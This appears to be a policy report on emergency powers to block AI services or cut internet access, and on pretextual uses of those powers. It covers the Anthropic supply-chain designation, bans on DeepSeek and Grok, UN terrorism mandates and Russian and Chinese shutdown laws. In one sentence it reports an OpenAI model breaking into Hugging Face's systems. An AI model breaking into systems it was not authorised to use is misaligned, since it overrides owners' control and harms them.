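- **Timing.** Officials wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered it. The records contained no earlier concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk, despite years of work together.
- **Changing reasons.** On 17 March, a senior official warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and warned about sabotaged updates instead. The government eventually accepted that the company had no access to Claude once the military had installed it.
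- **Inconsistent conduct.** The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. The White House later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.
- **Excessive scope.** The ban covered agencies with no role in national security, as well as contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

Most of this evidence came from emails, memos and sworn statements submitted to a judge in the lawsuit. The officials had also explained their anger on social media, which a more careful government would avoid. A Ugandan newspaper that doubted the security committee's recommendation in January had no comparable documents.

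A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result. Anthropic had to go there to challenge a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. The court refused to suspend the designation in April (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) and upheld it on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that Hegseth had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

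On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

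The two laws differ, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that much depends on the judge's approach. Judge Lin compared what officials claimed to fear with what they did. A court that sees technological risk as a matter for the minister will seldom make that comparison. A claim about a rogue AI would strongly encourage courts to defer to the minister, as cross-border terrorism encouraged India's Supreme Court to do.

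Judge Lin issued a first order 27 days after the announcements, faster than any court ruled in the shutdown cases from India, Kenya or West Africa. Even at that pace, a first ruling on the June export order would have come more than a week after the government lifted that order.

### Blocks on chatbots elsewhere

Other governments have mostly restricted chatbots over what they produced or how they handled personal data. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, has caused several of these disputes. The examples below include the American order for comparison.

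| Country and start date | Service | Stated reason | What the authorities restricted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Data protection | The company's handling of Italian users' data | No end date announced |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Data protection | New downloads of the app | About 10 weeks |
| Türkiye, July 2025 | Grok | Insults and a threat to public order | About 50 of Grok's posts | No end date announced |
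| Indonesia, January 2026 | Grok | Sexual deepfakes | The whole chatbot | 22 days |
| Malaysia, January 2026 | Grok | Sexual deepfakes | The whole chatbot | 12 days |
| United States, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | Access by foreign nationals, in effect everyone | 19 days |

In Türkiye, Grok produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors in Ankara asked a court to act on grounds of public order, and the court ordered particular posts blocked. This was the narrowest measure in the table but also the clearest case of censorship, because the order removed speech for being insulting. Insulting the president is a crime in Türkiye, so the government could object to the words openly and needed no pretext.

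Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI that month and considered their replies inadequate. The harm was real, and both countries restored access after the companies promised or introduced further safeguards, so there is little sign of a hidden motive. But although the complaint was about images, both governments blocked the whole chatbot, including for people who only wanted to ask it questions.

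Regulators can be more precise, as South Korea's was with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It stopped new downloads while the company brought its privacy practices into compliance, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

### Censorship or product safety

Switching off an AI service can be censorship even if every phone and website still works. People ask chatbots about the news, have them translate foreign reports and use them to draft articles, complaints and leaflets. Blocking a chatbot therefore limits people's freedom both to receive and to share information, much more than blocking a newspaper does.

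The main US sanctions statute bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", and US export rules exempt software that a company has published widely. Harvard Law Review traces both exceptions to First Amendment values of free access to information. Legion Legaltech argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers qualify as informational materials. However, the export statute that the Commerce Department used has no such limit, so a court could accept that argument and still uphold the order.

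The opposing view is that withdrawing a faulty model is ordinary product safety regulation, like recalling a car that fails in a crash, rather than censorship. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) uses the word "recall" in its title, although it criticises the government for improvising. An AI model can also act in ways that a book can't, such as breaking into a computer, and Grok's images harmed women who had never opened the app. If every restriction on a model counted as censorship, regulators could hardly protect such people.

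The comparison with cars works well when the fault has nothing to do with ideas. For example, a filter that stops a model from writing exploit code resembles a safety standard, even though code can be a form of expression. The comparison works badly when officials call an opinion a defect, as they did in Türkiye's order and as they would if they ordered a fix for a chatbot that gave "unsafe" answers about a protest. Judges could ask whether the government would have objected to the same function if people had used it to praise the president.

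The effect on users also depends on what other services they can use. In June 2026, people who lost Fable could still use Anthropic's older models or a rival's, so most of them lost quality and convenience rather than information. Cybersecurity workers lost more, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that a measure intended to stop attackers hurt defenders. Alternatives reduce the interference but don't make it lawful, just as banning one critical newspaper is still censorship when others are on sale.

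Blocking a chatbot completely also cuts off functions that have nothing to do with the problem. A regulator can usually require the company to disable image editing or filter one type of request. If it blocks the whole service instead, it should have to explain why the narrower fix wouldn't be enough, just as a government that cuts off a province should have to explain why it didn't isolate the data centre. Indonesia and Malaysia could say that they were dealing with a foreign company that was slow to cooperate, which is a good reason for a short block but a weak one for a long block.

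### Pretext in democracies and elsewhere

Elected governments issued most of the orders in the table, so democracy does not keep officials from restricting AI. The only court finding of pretext in these cases also comes from a democracy, but that doesn't show that democratic governments invent security threats more often than others. Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's reasons with its own records, and she was willing to rule against it. Where judges can't or won't do this, people could only suspect a pretext if a government behaved the same way.

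Her finding shows that pretexts can also be a problem in countries that don't routinely shut down the internet. Officials in a country with strong courts used a power meant for hostile saboteurs to punish a company for its opinions. The courts limited the damage, but that took a month, and the company was rich enough to sue. An activist group whose chatbot accounts had been suspended would have found it much harder to challenge the decision.

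We can't tell from these few cases how often officials would abuse a rogue-AI power. In each, people had asked a model to do something, objected to what it produced, or quarrelled with the company that made it, and no AI had escaped. Even after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the American political response was the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill aimed at companies and their models.

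None of these governments cut off a region from the internet to contain an AI. They could get what they wanted by giving orders to a company or blocking its service, although neither measure would stop copies of an AI already running on other people's computers.

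## What governments did with earlier international emergency mandates

No treaty yet requires governments to disconnect a rogue AI, so the closest evidence of such a mandate's effects comes from terrorism and pandemics. In 2001 the UN ordered every state to act against terrorism, and some governments used the resulting laws against protesters and journalists. The international health rules that applied to COVID-19 were narrower and required governments to explain some of their measures, but many governments still restricted the press. A mandate seems to help mainly governments that already want to misuse their powers, and requiring them to explain their measures may restrain some of them.

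### What Resolution 1373 required

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 1373* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states. The council had previously used its binding powers to react to the behaviour of particular states, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Making the world safe for democracy*, but this resolution placed general duties on every member state.

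The resolution required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' money without delay, deny them safe haven, and make terrorist acts serious offences under its own law. It did not define terrorism or set an end date, and it mentioned human rights only once, in a clause about granting refugee status.

States also had 90 days to report to a new committee on the steps they had taken. They had to show that they were doing enough against terrorism, but not that their measures were proportionate. A government that had just passed a sweeping law therefore had more to report than one that had decided its existing criminal law was adequate.

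The resolution mentioned communications technology only in a request that states share information about how terrorist groups used it. It contained no instruction to cut communications.

### How governments used the new laws

At least 51 countries had counterterrorism laws before September 2001. In the next 11 years, more than 140 countries passed or revised one, according to a survey by Human Rights Watch (2012). The survey found more than 130 laws that relied on vague terms such as "public order" without properly defining them, and five that did not define a terrorist act.

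Ethiopia's 2009 law covers "disruption or interference of a public service" for certain purposes, which could include a peaceful march that blocks traffic. In January 2012, an Ethiopian court convicted three journalists and two opposition politicians of terrorism offences. The evidence was mainly online articles criticising the government and telephone conversations about peaceful protests. In June 2011, a military court in Bahrain convicted 21 opposition leaders of national security crimes that included making critical speeches and joining street protests. It based some of the sentences on a 2006 counterterrorism law.

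El Salvador's 2006 anti-terrorism law did not explicitly define terrorism. The following year, the authorities used it to prosecute 13 people who had protested against a plan to decentralise the water supply, allegedly by blocking roads and throwing rocks at police. After an international outcry, the attorney general asked a special court to drop the charges, and it did so in February 2008.

These cases show how a government can use a loosely defined security power against its critics. They don't show how often this happens, because Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such laws, chose examples of abuse. A vague law may go unused, or prosecutors may use it only against people who plant bombs.

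### Whether the resolution caused the abuses

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has described the aftermath of the September 11 attacks of 2001 as an international state of emergency. International law normally restrains governments in a crisis, but in her account the UN Security Council pushed national leaders to take on more power, and they complied readily because they gained from it. An international mandate lets a government present a power it already wanted as a duty it owes to other states.

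Human Rights Watch reports that officials frequently cited the resolution to justify abusive laws. In 2009 Navanethem Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, said it had had "a very serious negative impact on human rights".

It is much harder to show that these governments would have behaved better without the resolution. Some had suffered major attacks of their own, and others were under pressure from the United States. The resolution also bound every state at once, so researchers have no exempt countries to use for comparison. Some vague laws also predated the resolution. Azerbaijan's 1999 law, passed two years earlier, defined terrorism to include acts aimed at "undermining public security".

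Russia mostly relabelled an existing conflict, presenting its war against Chechen separatists as a struggle against international terrorism. Uzbekistan had been imprisoning Muslims for unapproved religious activity since the 1990s, but it intensified the crackdown after September 2001 and called it part of the global fight against terrorism. The new justification may have made the repression worse, though the government might have intensified it anyway. El Salvador is a better example of abuse that might not have happened otherwise, because prosecutors used a law passed after the resolution. Even there, they could presumably have charged the rock-throwers with ordinary crimes.

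Governments also passed very different laws under the same resolution. At least 15 passed counterterrorism laws that specifically protect peaceful dissent. Under Australia's criminal code, for example, protest and industrial action aren't terrorism unless people intend to cause death, serious injury or a serious risk to public safety. The resolution allowed such protections, so the governments that wrote the worst laws bear much of the responsibility for them. But by not defining terrorism, the council also gave up its best means of telling those governments that they had gone too far.

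The council corrected some of this later. From 2003 it told states in its resolutions to comply with human rights law when fighting terrorism. In 2005 the monitoring committee's staff gained a human rights adviser, but the adviser was not allowed to advise the committee itself until 2006. By then many states had already legislated. Human Rights Watch found in 2012 that the council had still not reformed most of the mandates that worried experts.

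*International authority and the emergency problematique*, a study of international organisations in crises, finds that their emergency powers tend to become permanent. If that applies to AI, states would have to write limits on any power to order disconnections into the original agreement, since they may not be able to add them later while the fear that led to the power lasts.

### What the health regulations allow

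Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) hears from a committee of experts and then decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. If it is, WHO can issue temporary recommendations, which aren't binding and lapse after three months unless it renews them.

Under Article 43, a state may take stronger health measures than WHO recommends. It must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not restrict travel and trade, or intrude on people, more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure significantly disrupts international traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider.

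Under this ceiling mechanism, the mandate describes the expected response, and a government that goes further must explain itself to other states. But WHO cannot penalise a state that ignores it, and in early 2020 many governments closed their borders against WHO's advice, some without sending the required explanation. The duty to report also covers only travel and trade, so a government that arrested a journalist for criticising its hospitals did not have to report the arrest under Article 43.

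### Restrictions on speech during COVID-19

Many governments restricted the press. The V-Dem Institute compared pandemic measures in 144 countries, from March 2020 to June 2021, with standards drawn partly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It recorded major violations of media freedom in 66 countries between March and June 2020.

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree with no end date. The same law allowed prison terms of up to five years for some reporting about the virus, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*. Several other countries made "fake news" a crime without defining it.

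Researchers using V-Dem's data found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and reported deaths from COVID-19. This weakens the argument that harsh measures were necessary to save lives, although countries counted deaths differently, and some governments may have acted harshly because they expected a worse outbreak.

The health regulations did not call for press censorship. Governments censored the press under their own laws and used the emergency as the justification. Even a carefully limited AI agreement might not prevent censorship, because a government could cite the official finding of an emergency and ignore the limits that came with it.

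### Notifying other states

Some evidence suggests that formal procedure restrains governments. A state derogates formally when it suspends rights in an emergency and gives the notice required by Article 4 of the Covenant. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares governments that derogated formally with governments that did not.

Among countries where democracy was already declining, those that formally derogated were less likely than those that skipped the procedure to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies, or to commit major violations of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture. Derogation was also associated with a lower risk of discriminatory policies in countries where democracy was not declining.

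Governments choose whether to give notice, so the ones that did may simply have been more willing to follow rules. The study's separate analysis of backsliding countries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also found that derogation in those countries did not always protect media transparency, the right most relevant to an internet shutdown.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

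A state of emergency shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive and usually reduces people's rights. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency.

In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney argue that even aspiring dictators want to look democratic, because openly seizing power could provoke an uprising or foreign intervention. An emergency gives them extra powers under a "guise of legitimacy". Their example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The coup attempt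 was real, but it is hard to believe that it required all of these measures.

The 75% figure is uncertain. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the study, put it at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the result depends considerably on how the researchers built their model.

A bigger problem is that governments inclined to repress people may also declare more emergencies. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 democracies are going to erode whatever happens. Suppose too that 32% of those 100 governments declare an emergency, compared with 20% of the other 900. The numbers are invented, but they produce the published result:

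- With an emergency: 32 ÷ (32 + 180) ≈ 15.1% erode.
- Without one: 68 ÷ (68 + 720) ≈ 8.6% erode.

The first rate is about 75% higher than the second, even though no declaration in this example caused any harm. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for economic development, inequality and other factors, but nobody can fully adjust for a leader's intentions. They acknowledge this difficulty by comparing an emergency to a fever, because an emergency can be a symptom of a democracy's decline as well as a cause.

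### Whether the type of emergency matters

Studying natural disasters can reduce this problem, because governments don't control when an earthquake happens. They can still choose whether to declare an emergency afterwards.

In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) grouped emergencies by their stated reason, using data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Democratic institutions got worse when governments declared an emergency over armed conflict or mass protest. Emergencies over terrorism had no clear effect, and those over natural disasters were associated with improvements in most of the institutions they measured. They published detailed figures only for disasters.

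The improvement, 0.22 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, looks too large to be an effect of the declaration. A more likely explanation is that governments make formal declarations more often during their country's more democratic periods.

Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found a similar pattern in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over human-caused domestic events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. However, IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* reports that repeated disasters can also cause democratic decline, mainly because governments find emergency measures hard to give up.

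If the type of emergency does matter, it may be because protest and conflict give a government human opponents to suppress. A rogue AI, like a natural disaster, would not, as long as officials treated it as a runaway machine. But if they accused the opposition of releasing it, helping it or spreading its messages, the emergency would look much more like those associated with decline.

### Emergency constitutions

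About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules on emergencies. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt scored these rules from 0 to 1 on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. The second score, the benefits index, covers powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media.

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over COVID-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt used data from 158 countries to estimate what made a government declare one on a given day. Their benefits index measures the powers a government gains by declaring an emergency. If they used natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 in this index multiplied the odds of a declaration by about 2.3, and a doubling of recorded infections multiplied them by about 2.1. The estimate for the index is good evidence that governments respond to the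 powers they would gain. The estimate for infections contradicts the article's conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

The evidence on press freedom is also weaker than the article's summary suggests. Bjørnskov and Voigt write that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom, and they recorded 132 incidents, including arrests of journalists and new restrictive laws. But governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to be responsible for an incident than those that had not. The clearest difference was among autocracies, where 52% of those whose constitutions offered many emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered few.

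In the same article, Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise their earlier work on natural disasters, which found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. They infer that leaders used the powers for their own advantage. But unprepared or badly run states might also be more likely to write such powers into their constitutions, which could explain the higher death tolls.

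Governments also avoided emergency rules when they had easier ways to act. Democracies with strong powers to rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency over COVID-19, and India imposed a strict national lockdown without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government used quasi-emergency mechanisms that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Likewise, a government that can already suspend internet service under ordinary law could do so without using a strict AI emergency procedure.

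Strict rules don't guarantee obedience either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful declarations were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that democracies were substantially more likely to have unlawful emergencies during the pandemic. One possible reason is that democratic leaders face more limits that they can break. The study also found more unlawful behaviour under more permissive provisions, so giving governments broader emergency powers doesn't seem to keep them within the law.

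Other scholars are less pessimistic. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argue that courts, parliaments and regional governments constrained many national leaders during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that courts in many countries heard dozens of cases because leaders kept trying to exceed their powers. Both accounts can be right. Scheppele and David Pozen also described the opposite failure, in which leaders such as Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro did too little to protect people. In an AI emergency, a government might similarly refuse to isolate a dangerous data centre because the centre earned it money.

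### Which designs excuse abuse and which limit it

The three international mandates differ most in what they made governments explain.

| Mandate | What a government had to explain | Time limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | What it had done against terrorism | None | Many vague laws, and some prosecutions of critics |
| International Health Regulations | Extra measures that disrupted travel or trade | Three months for WHO's recommendations, renewable | Many unexplained border closures, and press restrictions the rules didn't address |
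| Derogation under the Covenant | Which rights it had suspended, and why | As long as the emergency strictly requires | Less abuse among backsliding states that gave notice |

The mandate with the worst record left the danger undefined, had no end date and required governments only to prove that they had acted. But three cases can't show which of these features caused the harm, especially since terrorism also gave governments human enemies, which they mostly lacked in a pandemic. The evidence for requiring governments to justify any excess is somewhat better, because the derogation study compares governments that faced the same virus at the same time.

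Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that every emergency have a fixed time limit and that laws passed during an emergency expire when it ends unless parliament passes them again in the normal way. They also favour review by judges afterwards, although they admit experience with it has been mixed.

An AI agreement could borrow from Article 43 by requiring any government that cut its networks to send its technical evidence to an international body within 48 hours. In a four-day blackout like Uganda's, the evidence would be due about halfway through. Foreign experts could then say publicly that it was unconvincing while people were still offline. The government might still refuse to reconnect them, as many governments refused to reopen their borders.

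### How far the comparison carries to disconnection

The terrorism precedent is most useful for judging how a mandate might come about. The Security Council bound every state in less than three weeks, without negotiating a treaty. If a rogue AI did serious damage, frightened governments could order one another to acquire disconnection powers just as quickly, and might leave "rogue AI" undefined, as the council did with "terrorism". This is the best argument for drafting the limits in advance, as Chatham House proposes.

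Terrorism laws are a less reliable guide to how often governments would misuse emergency AI powers. A government loses very little by prosecuting a journalist, but shutting down the internet reduces its tax revenue and angers banks, businesses and its own supporters. Full shutdowns under an AI mandate might therefore be rarer than abusive prosecutions under terrorism laws. Blocking platforms and suspending chatbot accounts do a government little harm, so terrorism laws are a better guide to how often it would misuse those measures.

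A late court ruling would also do less to remedy an election blackout than it did for the Salvadoran protesters. They benefited when the court dropped their charges months later, because they no longer faced prison. After a blackout, voters would already have cast their ballots without the information they missed.

Outsiders could verify the danger of the pandemic, unlike that of a rogue-AI emergency. Hospitals filled up, foreign laboratories could test samples, and every country could detect the virus within its own borders. Governments still used the pandemic to restrict the press. They would find it easier to exaggerate a danger that only a few engineers and intelligence officers could examine.

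Declaring an emergency over AI could also activate powers unrelated to AI. *The architecture of emergency constitutions* describes provisions that let the executive censor the press and use the army within the country, and often let the police search private homes without a warrant. If a country's constitution grants all of these powers together, an AI treaty with no censorship provisions could still lead to censorship, because the government would only need the treaty to help it declare the emergency.

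## Which states have sought powers to disconnect

No state is known to have proposed an international rule on disconnecting networks to stop a rogue AI. Russia would be the most worrying sponsor of such a rule, because it is one of the few states that often shut down the internet, have written broad powers to disconnect networks into law and campaign abroad for treaties on "information security".

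If a state uses shutdowns, that is poor evidence that it has passed a law allowing them or asked other states to approve them, and the same is true in reverse. Myanmar had the most recorded shutdowns in 2025 but has not led a campaign for a treaty. Since 1942, a US statute has let the president close communications networks, but no president has used it on the internet. China had only two recorded shutdowns in 2025, yet it has promoted international rules on harmful information since 2011.

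### Russia's powers at home

Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019. It required internet operators to install equipment that lets the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter and reroute their traffic, and it allowed Roskomnadzor to take over management of the whole network in response to a threat. The legislators who proposed it presented it as a defence against the United States, whose 2018 cyber strategy they called aggressive. They said they feared foreigners would disconnect Russia from the internet, but the law also gave Russian officials the means to disconnect it.

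New rules on this "centralised management" took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rules for centralised management of public communications network*. They run until March 2032 and cover natural or man-made threats to the network's stability, as well as threats to its security, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025) lists large outages, cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and loss of access to domestic or foreign networks as triggers. In any of these cases, Roskomnadzor may isolate or reroute traffic inside Russia. A rogue AI that broke into Russian computers would count as a cyberattack, so the government could act within Russia without a clause on AI. A senior lawmaker said there were no plans to cut Russia off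 from the global internet.

In February 2026, Russia's parliament gave the Federal Security Service (FSB) a power with even fewer conditions. Mobile operators must block cellular and fixed-line internet when the FSB demands it, even if nobody alleges a security threat, according to Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026). RFE/RL reported that the president's legal acts define when the FSB may do this and that operators are not liable for complying.

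The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026) reports that 13 members of the lower house voted against the bill, and that an official had said some of its language was deliberately vague to "confuse enemies". It also cites the independent journalist Farida Rustamova's report that the FSB was already ordering shutdowns under a secret decree President Putin had signed the previous August. If she is right, the new law mostly gave legal cover to an existing practice. Those earlier shutdowns would also fail the test of legality in human rights law, because nobody can check an order against a decree they aren't allowed to read.

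Many of Russia's mobile shutdowns responded to a real drone threat, but officials have used the same period to build more lasting controls. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) argues that the capital's outages in early 2026 were probably "about more than security concerns" and fit an effort to refine how the country could be isolated. The government has also drawn up a whitelist of websites and essential services that stay available during outages. Like Uganda's exemptions, the whitelist makes a shutdown easier to sustain.

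### China's emergency clause

China cut most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, later provided a clear statutory basis for such restrictions. It lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in designated areas to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major security incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on the restriction or approve it.

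The Chinese clause is narrower than Russia's FSB law, which requires neither a stated threat nor a cabinet decision, but it sets no time limit and gives courts no role. Its reference to a "major security incident" could easily include a rogue AI.

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, also names AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how the authorities are extending their four phases of emergency management to AI: prevention, warning, response and recovery. According to the paper, they had yet to develop concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning. These plans do not commit officials to cutting a region's internet because of an AI, but the Cybersecurity Law would let them do so.

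### The American statute and the 2010 bill

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or place them under government control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress extended the section to wire networks in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but only for a war or a threat of war. The power over wire networks expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

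Mobile phones use radio, so a president could try to use Section 706 to shut down mobile networks by declaring a rogue AI a national emergency. Data centres mostly connect by fibre, which the statute's wire provision would presumably cover. That provision requires war or a threat of war, and a runaway program is not obviously either. A president could therefore cut off the public's phones more easily than the computers running the AI. No court has tested this reading, because no president has tried to use Section 706 on the internet.

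In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. Operators of the most important infrastructure would then have had to carry out emergency measures, limited to the least disruptive ones feasible. A declaration would have lasted 30 days and been renewable, although the version a Senate committee approved required Congress's consent after 120 days. Critics called the proposal an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors replied that it would restrain a president more than Section 706 did. But Lieberman had weakened that defence by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

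The bill became much harder to defend in late January 2011, when President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off nearly all of Egypt from the internet for five days during mass protests. American critics asked what would stop a president from doing the same in the United States. The three senators condemned the Egyptian shutdown and denied that their bill would have allowed one. In February they introduced a new version, which stated that no federal official had the authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. A 2020 attempt in Congress to repeal the Section 706 powers also failed.

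So a foreign government's abuse of a power led American lawmakers to prohibit the same abuse in their own bill. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such prohibition, although its listed measures concern AI companies and their users. Sponsors who don't want the Act to reach networks would give up little by adding one.

### The codes of conduct for information security

China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security bloc, in 2001. Its early members treated information as a security matter years before most governments had an AI policy. The SCO's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* expresses concern about uses of technology that endanger international stability, in civilian life and in war.

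China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations in 2011. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them in sponsoring a revised version in 2015, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (2015) records. The code was to be voluntary, and the General Assembly never adopted either version.

The original *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains no clause on disconnecting networks. It came closest to approving shutdowns when it reaffirmed each state's right to protect its "information space" from threats and disturbance under its own laws. Signatories would also have pledged to help curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's political, economic and social stability. A government could have used this pledge to ask its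 neighbours to silence exiled critics.

The original International Code of Conduct for Information Security would have given people the right to seek and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws". Making the right depend on national law reversed the rule in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a national law that restricts speech must meet an international test of necessity. The 2015 version came closer to existing law by repeating the Covenant's own list of permitted restrictions. McKune (2015) nonetheless concluded in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* that the revised code raised significant human rights concerns.

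The sponsors were also worried about dependence on foreign technology. The 2011 code asked states to prevent others from using their own resources and core technologies to undermine a country's independent control of its networks. The main concern then was American dominance of the internet. The same argument now applies to AI because, according to Dickinson in *AI explained*, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

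### The Dubai conference

In December 2012, delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to rewrite the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries' networks connect. They had 1,275 proposals to consider, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Regional blocs submitted many of them, as a compilation by ITU (2012) shows, so the record often doesn't reveal which government wanted a particular phrase.

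The conference is often remembered as a fight over government control of the internet. Of the 144 eligible delegations, 89 signed the new text, including Russia, China and Iran, but also Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. The United States, the EU and Japan refused, as did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, according to IP-Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012). India, which has since had hundreds of shutdowns, did not sign either. Whether a government signed is therefore a poor guide to how it treats its own internet users.

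The vote that ended the negotiations was on a clause recognising every member state's right of access to international telecommunications services. Its supporters included states under American sanctions, which feared that others could cut them off. The clause passed and is now in the treaty's preamble. It protects governments from being disconnected by one another, but does nothing for people whose own government disconnects them. A country could, however, cite the clause against any rogue-AI rule that let its neighbours isolate it.

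The new treaty hardly changed the law on shutdowns. Under ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations*, a state that exercises its existing right to suspend services must notify the organisation immediately. The 1988 version contained almost the same duty and, according to ITU, still binds the states that didn't sign the new one. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) found that the proposals most threatening to an open internet had failed, but warned that some adopted wording could legitimise greater government authority.

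### Russia's cybercrime treaty

Russia has had more success with its proposals on computer crime than with those on telecommunications. The leading treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001 and 82 countries have joined. Russia helped prepare it but never signed. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia presented its own draft in July 2016 at a forum for intelligence chiefs that the FSB hosted in St Petersburg. The version it took to the UN the following year covered "information crime", a broader term that could include what people write. Just Security describes Russia's many international proposals on information security as offshoots of its domestic policies.

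The General Assembly agreed in 2019 to draft a treaty and adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. By then negotiators had removed much of what Russia wanted. In a statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text omitted its articles on the most dangerous crimes, including terrorism and extremism. The finished convention deals mainly with hacking, online fraud, sexual abuse of children and the sharing of electronic evidence.

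The convention neither requires nor authorises shutdowns, but it does oblige members to be able to intercept a person's internet traffic in real time, or have internet providers do it, so they can help foreign investigators. Critics fear that authoritarian governments could misuse the treaty, as Tennant notes, but they would probably do so through surveillance and requests for evidence about dissidents abroad. The convention even makes it a crime to seriously hinder a computer system "without right", though a government would say that its shutdown order gave operators that right.

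By November 2026 the convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (Antipov, 2026). It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Russia planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of the year and ratify it with reservations.

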